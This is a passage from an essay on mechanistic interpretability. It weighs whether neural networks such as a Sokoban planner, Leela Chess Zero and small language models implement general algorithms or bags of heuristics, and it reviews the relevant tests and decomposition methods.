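Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found much of the procedure in the weights of a similar network. The network's internal grid has 96 channels, each with one value per square. The researchers identified 59 of them as path channels, which hold the planned routes. Many path channels stand for a single direction, so high activity on a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will be pushed right. When the researchers erased what 37 randomly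 chosen path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 41%. Doing the same to the 37 channels that hold no routes lowered it by 10.5%.

Small sets of weights, called kernels, extend the routes. Some take "push right from this square" and add "push right from the next square", while others extend a route around a corner. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers used this account to choose a change to the network: they multiplied the route-extending kernels by 1.4. The network then solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

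A sparse tool could make this planner look like a bag of heuristics. With one feature for each square and direction, a 10-by-10 board would need 400 features, and a single kernel would appear as dozens of separate connections. Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this problem because the network's design applies the same kernels to every square. A language model's design doesn't guarantee that it treats different words, such as "rabbit" and "night", in the same way.

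The network is biased towards continuing straight and, when two routes are equally good, towards going down rather than right. It tends to choose short routes only because they connect first. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels. But the network applies the same steps on every square of every level, so its procedure is an imprecise general algorithm by the definition used here.

### Looking ahead in chess

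Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a network with an external search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, then looked for signs of the player's second move (the third overall, counting the opponent's reply).

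The researchers patched in activity from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the right first move by an amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching most other squares had a much smaller effect. One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this link usually did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the model.

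These results show that the network uses future moves on difficult puzzles, but not that it compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of such comparison. In positions with two good options, interfering with the later move of one line often made the network favour the other. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh.

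In the same study, Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The head that Jenner's team identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, especially if checkmate follows. Another head matters more in longer lines without checkmate, and for some kinds of position no single head stands out. This specialisation looks like a set of heuristics, but the first head seems to respond to the same pattern of moves whether it occurs at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, as a reusable step would.

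A network can also have an algorithm and not act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output didn't. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these positions. Most of the right moves began sacrifices, and the last layers replaced them with safer ones. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. So a wrong answer doesn't show that a planner is missing, because a heuristic may have overridden it.

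### Search built from heuristics

The heuristics hypothesis holds that everything a neural network does, including search and planning, is a composition of heuristics. A heuristic here is any simple, local function learned from training data. Each layer contains many of them, and later layers use their outputs.

Critics object that the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis rules nothing out, because any computation can be divided into simple functions if the bag is large enough. Supporters concede this but say their real claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces. That wouldn't guarantee that people could understand the whole, since a computer made of millions of logic gates is hard to understand even though each gate is easy. One critic suggested that the hypothesis would make predictions if it set limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones and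 has fewer than five uses.

The Sokoban network can be described as both a planner and a set of heuristics, and which term to use depends partly on the level of description. The rule "If the route goes right here, continue it right on the next square" is a heuristic in this broad sense. The network applies it at squares across the board and combines it with rules for erasing blocked routes, and together these rules perform a search.

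A network that had learned a separate rule for each square would also consist of heuristics, but it would have no rules for squares outside a 10-by-10 board, and strengthening its existing rules wouldn't add any. The Sokoban network isn't a bag of heuristics in the narrower sense used here, because one procedure unites its rules.

### What would count against one planner

A CLT could produce different features for different goals from a single planning mechanism, so finding such features in a language model wouldn't be evidence against a unified planner. Better evidence against one would be a model that clearly planned both forwards and backwards in two tasks, such as rhyming and working back from a given answer, but used separate mechanisms for each task.

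Researchers could test whether two tasks use separate planning machinery by intervening on the model's own attention heads and neurons. If the machinery is separate, removing the parts that retrieve and use goals in either task should leave planning in the other almost intact. Copying a goal from one prompt to another should affect planning when both prompts involve the same task, but not when the tasks differ. Neither result would be enough alone, because two tasks might encode goals differently and still feed them into one mechanism, and damage to a single mechanism can affect one task more than another. But if both results showed nearly complete separation, it would be hard to argue that the tasks share a planner, however the tools had divided up the features.

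The Qwen-3 models are poor candidates for this test, because even the largest showed little backward planning in couplets.

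## How could anyone tell a split algorithm from real heuristics?

The test for a shared planner compares two tasks. Researchers can also look for other ways a single mechanism would behave differently from a set of separate rules. All of these tests can give misleading results.

| Test | If one mechanism is at work | If the rules are separate | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an internal variable to a new value | The answer changes as the algorithm requires, whatever the input | The answer changes correctly on some inputs only | A flexible search can find a variable that the model never uses |
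| Move activity to another task | The second task carries on from the new value | Nothing happens, or only the final answer changes | Two tasks can share a code for answers and nothing else |
| Try inputs that the tool never saw in training | A correct description still matches the network | A list of cases has gaps | Broad heuristics also cover new inputs |
| Compare several tools | Their parts differ but rebuild the same structure | They find the same rules with the same boundaries | Tools with the same bias make the same cuts |
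| Look for a shorter description that is equally accurate | One formula generates all the parts | Nothing is much shorter than the full list | Separate rules can follow a regular pattern |

### Setting a variable

If a network adds digits with a dial, moving the pointer should change the answer correctly from any starting position and with any second digit. If the network uses a lookup table, such a change should rarely give a sensible answer, unless an unrestricted alignment map does the computation itself. Failure doesn't rule out a dial, either, because the change may push the activity to values that the network never normally produces.

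Even an exhaustive search may not single out one explanation. In the small XOR network described at the start, Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to map their two candidate algorithms onto the neurons so that every intervention had the predicted effect. They also searched in the opposite order, first for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then for logic gates that fit the neurons in those parts. This gave 85 circuits with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all.

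As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to about 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't narrow the interpretations to one either.

These numbers may exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out explanations, and many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different neurons. The counts also fell when a network had to compute several logic functions at once, although they didn't fall noticeably further beyond four functions. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

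### Moving to another task or another kind of input

Patching between tasks supplied the best evidence for shared addition in Llama. It guards against some of these false matches because nobody has fitted the variable to transfer from one task to the other.

Researchers can also test whether a circuit found on one kind of input works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this with variants of the same task, for example by adding a third person to the sentences in which a model has to name the recipient. Circuits from one variant often failed on another. In all three models tested, some pairs of recipient-task variants had circuits that each failed on the other variant.

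This seems to conflict with Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiments, in which connections that looked specialised for rare or common words worked almost as well on the other kind. But replacing a common word with a rare one doesn't change the steps of the task, while adding a person might. A circuit can also fail because the extraction method removed too much. For example, if an algorithm has a step that two-person sentences don't need, a search using only those sentences will leave that step out.

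Sometimes a circuit for one variant works on a second variant, but the second variant's circuit doesn't work on the first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that one mechanism might then include the other, or the two might be distinct and partly overlap.

### Inputs that the tool has never seen

Suppose someone trains a transcoder on many sums but leaves out every case of 6 + 9. The network's own training included such sums, and it gets them right. A transcoder that has captured a general algorithm should still predict the layer's output for 6 + 9, while one that has learned a lookup table should fail.

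Success rules out a table in the transcoder, but not a bag of heuristics. A model that used the 29 parity and remainder rules from the start of this discussion would also pass, because the transcoder could learn the two rules that apply to 6 + 9 from other sums.

If a transcoder trained without 6 + 9 fails on that pair, the failure doesn't show whether the lookup table came from the transcoder or the network. The transcoder would also fail if the network had a separate entry for 6 + 9, because nothing in the transcoder's training would have revealed that entry. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which pairs were missing from the network's own training. Researchers know this for small networks trained on modular addition. Planted toy models, Jacobian matching and performance guarantees don't depend on finding such pairs.

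### When tools disagree

If a model represents a quantity on a single curve, two tools may cut the curve in different places, but the pieces from either tool should reconstruct it. If the model uses real heuristics, both tools should find the same boundaries between them. Different circuit-finding methods give results that differ more than we would expect in either case.

Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches of GPT-2 for a circuit that names the recipient in a sentence, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits. The circuits averaged about 930 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points still shared only 20 connections.

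Other search methods were sensitive to details irrelevant to the task. One returned different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it examined the attention heads, and another when they changed the names in the prompts.

The 11 shared connections may not be the core of the mechanism, even though they were enough on their own for more than 90% accuracy and just three of them gave 86.7%. Removing any one of those three from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When the team split the task by the order of the names, they also found accurate circuits that used none of the three.

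Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the same task coexist in the model. Their evidence supports this less directly than it supports the claim that many circuits can do the task, because their main method sets everything outside a circuit to zero. That shows what the circuit can do alone, not how much the intact model relies on it. Either way, the low overlap between circuits isn't evidence of heuristics, because all the circuits handle the same inputs rather than each covering part of the task.

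### The baseline of a random network

Agreement that a model contains narrow, easily described features is also weaker evidence than it seems. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described each sampled feature using texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts were the ones that activated the feature.

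In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They did little better than chance only when the researchers gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. Even in a random network, each word normally keeps its own vector, which is enough for an SAE to find features that respond to particular words.

One remaining difference was that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those in random networks stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline and using more specific measures of how abstract features are.

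In arithmetic, a feature for numbers ending in 6 is weak evidence of a learned rule if a randomised copy of the model also has one. Features for 6 + 9 would be stronger evidence if the randomised copy lacks them. Running the same tool on a network known to use a general algorithm would be just as useful. If the tool returns a list of narrow rules there too, a similar list from a language model is weak evidence that the model uses real heuristics.

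### A thousand weights or ten numbers

Suppose a tool has described last-digit addition as a lookup table, with a weight from each pair of digits *a* and *b* to each possible answer *c*. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 weights. If a dial lies beneath the table, each weight should depend only on how far the answer is from the place where the pointer stops:

*W*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *g*((*a* + *b* − *c*) mod 10),

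where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. There are only ten possible remainders, so ten numbers should reproduce all 1,000 weights. For example, the weights from 6 + 9 to 4, from 2 + 5 to 6 and from 0 + 0 to 9 should be equal, since each of these answers is one place before the right one.

To check this, a researcher can sort the weights into ten groups of 100 by remainder and measure how much of the variation in the weights the group averages explain. The expected share is 0.9% for 1,000 unrelated random weights and 100% for a perfect dial, whose weights depend only on the remainder.

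It is also 100% for a perfect table and for the 29 parity and remainder rules. Here are the ten numbers for each, if a table entry gives one point to the right answer and each of the 29 rules gives one point to every answer it promotes:

| (*a* + *b* − *c*) mod 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
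| Dial | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 29 rules | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The test is good at detecting gaps. If the rule for an even digit followed by an odd digit is missing from the 29 rules, the ten averages explain only 76% of the variation. The averages also help distinguish a dial from a table, because a dial gives high scores to the answers next to the right one and a table gives them nothing.

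But the symmetry doesn't show that the weights come from a shared mechanism. If all 100 sums are equally common in the training data, training will strengthen 100 separate entries by about the same amount, so their weights will be about equal even though the entries are independent. This symmetry comes from the data. A transcoder trained on evenly distributed sums could add symmetry of its own in the same way.

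Uneven data gives a better test. Some sums are much more common than others in ordinary text, so separate entries should differ in strength, at least until training has brought them all close to some maximum. If the weights for rare and common sums still follow the same ten numbers, a shared mechanism is more likely.

Someone could also retrain the network to give wrong answers to a few sums that add 9, then test the other sums that add 9. Those answers would all change if retraining altered how far the dial turns for 9, but not if it altered only table entries. Unchanged answers wouldn't rule out a dial, however, because the network may have learned a few exceptions on top of it.

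A general algorithm can also fail the test. In the Pizza networks, the score for each answer also depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, which ten numbers can't capture but a slightly longer formula can.

### How long is a description?

The symmetry test is a special case of looking for a shorter description. Under the principle of minimum description length, a description must include any corrections needed to reproduce the data exactly, so a neat formula with hundreds of exceptions may be no shorter than a list. The shortest description can also combine an algorithm with heuristics. If a network used a dial for 97 of the 100 sums and had memorised the other three, the shortest description would probably be the dial plus three exceptions.

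Deciding what the description should cover is harder. Sparse tools are designed to use few parts for each input. Any one sum uses one table entry or two of the 29 rules, so counting active parts favours the table, even though it has 100 entries in total.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that SAEs look for short descriptions of a network's activations, while their own method looks for short descriptions of the weights that each input uses. People ultimately want a short description of the computation, but according to the paper, there is no principled general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

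### Decomposing the weights

Their method belongs to a family called parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights rather than its activity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into components that add up to the original. Training favours simple components and the use of as few as possible on each input. Every component is a share of the network's own weights, whereas a transcoder can introduce units that the network doesn't have.

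That alone doesn't prevent a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone could cheat by making up, for each input, a component that produces the right output by itself, and then adding one leftover component so that the total equals the original weights. Each input then needs only one component, and nobody has to look inside the network to construct them.

Later versions prevent this by requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the unneeded components is present, in whole or in part. Suppose a layer passes on the position of the dial's pointer unchanged. Someone could split this operation into ten pieces, one for each position. Each piece measures how far the pointer extends toward that piece's position and writes that amount in the same direction. If the pointer is at 5, the piece for 5 gives the right output alone, which makes it look like one of ten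 rules. But this split fails the test, because adding the pieces for 6 and 7 moves the output about 24 degrees past 5, which is closer to 6. With all ten pieces present, the output points in the right direction but is five times the correct length. The operation would pass the test if it were split into two pieces, one for each axis.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced this requirement. Its method divides each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A small extra network predicts which pieces an input needs, and training scales the others down by random amounts.

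### Results in toy models

One of the 2025 toy models has to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input, with only 50 neurons, so each neuron helps with several functions. Attribution-based decomposition found a component for each function, but some components also carried part of a second function. This was more common when the neurons were spread over two layers.

The stochastic version separated the functions more cleanly than attribution-based decomposition. It also gave a different answer for the weights that carry the neurons' results onwards. The earlier method had split these weights into 100 components, roughly one per input, while the stochastic version found 50 pieces that work together on every input, which amounts to a single component. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier result was a mistake caused by a poor choice of how many components could be active. When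 they penalised active pieces too heavily, their own method also split these weights into about 100 pieces.

A method designed to avoid decomposition artifacts can still produce them under the wrong settings. Reconstruction errors rose when the penalty was too strong, which was a warning sign. But the researchers weren't sure beforehand which answer was correct, even in a toy model they had designed.

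Another toy model contains a layer that passes two numbers on unchanged. A transcoder could keep dividing this operation into more and narrower features. When the stochastic method had 20 pieces available, it used two, the fewest that can perform the operation. This is direct evidence that the method can represent a shared operation without splitting it unnecessarily, though this operation is about as simple as possible.

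### A small language model

The 2026 version replaces some of the random changes with an adversarial search for the combination of unneeded pieces that damages the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) used it to decompose 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text.

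One test for splitting varied the number of pieces available to the method from half to four times the original number. The method used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces each time, by a stricter count. Transcoders trained for comparison used almost all their features, however many they had. If making more pieces available doesn't increase the number used, the pieces probably reflect something about the network and not the size of the tool.

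The decomposition also found a mechanism in one layer that spans several attention heads: two pieces that are needed on more than 96% of tokens make these heads attend to recent words. Someone who studied each head separately would have split this mechanism and described much the same behaviour several times.

However, the objective favors narrow pieces because it includes a penalty that encourages pieces to matter on as few inputs as possible. Only the requirement about unneeded pieces keeps them from becoming too narrow. The opposite error also occurred, as some pieces apparently took part in two unrelated computations.

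The match to the model is still rough. Predictions made with only the needed pieces were about as good as the original model's after 12% of its training. Damaging combinations found in 20 search steps changed the output moderately, and those found in 160 steps made it useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. Their detailed circuits concern pronouns and closing brackets, not arithmetic. They are also attribution graphs, so they don't give the function that connects one piece to another.

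### Scaling up

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) scaled a different method to larger models. It decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components, but only single matrices in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. For each component, a language model had to pick which of five examples didn't belong, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 62% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Qwen, compared with 20% and 22% for the adversarial method.

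Part of this gain comes from dropping the requirement about unneeded components, which is what makes parameter decomposition useful for this question. Cao and colleagues left it out because it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. They argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and they choose among them by tying each component to a sparse feature of the model's activity. Without the requirement, little prevents the method from splitting a shared operation into many narrow components, as an SAE can. Heap and colleagues' results are also a reason not to treat easily described components as evidence that a decomposition is faithful.

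The version that best protects against splitting can currently be applied to a whole model only if the model is small, but the models whose arithmetic researchers have studied most closely have billions of parameters.

### Does the question always have an answer?

A complete set of rules and an algorithm can be the same function. If *d* is *a* + *b* − *c*, the total score that the 29 rules give to an answer is exactly

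0.7 + 0.5 cos(180° × *d*) + 0.4 cos(72° × *d*) + 0.4 cos(144° × *d*).

Each cosine is the contribution of one dial. One dial has two positions, and the other two have five positions each but turn at different rates. For every sum, the rules and the three dials give the same score to every possible answer, right or wrong, so no test based only on these scores can distinguish them.

Looking inside the network might distinguish a split algorithm from real heuristics. If 29 separate neurons apply the rules, someone can remove one rule without changing the others. If a few groups of neurons represent angles, damaging one group should cause errors across sums in a pattern that follows those angles. But there is no sharp line between these possibilities, and Llama's two parity neurons fall somewhere in between.

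The remaining difference between a split algorithm and real heuristics is how much structure their parts share. At one extreme, the network stores a table, and we can't infer how it stores the hundredth entry from the other 99. At the other, a few parts determine all the rest. A network can also be in between. For example, it might compute parity with one operation for all numbers but store each number's remainder after division by 5 separately. For such a network, reporting how much the shared structure shortens the description, and on which inputs the shorter description fails, is more informative than choosing between "algorithm" and "heuristics".

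Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. They suggest that people could accept several explanations of a network if each one lets them predict and control what the network does. This standard works well for questions such as whether a model will handle an unfamiliar sum, or whether disabling one part will stop a behaviour everywhere. The choice between two descriptions is a matter of convenience unless they give different answers to at least one such question, in which case an experiment could decide between them.
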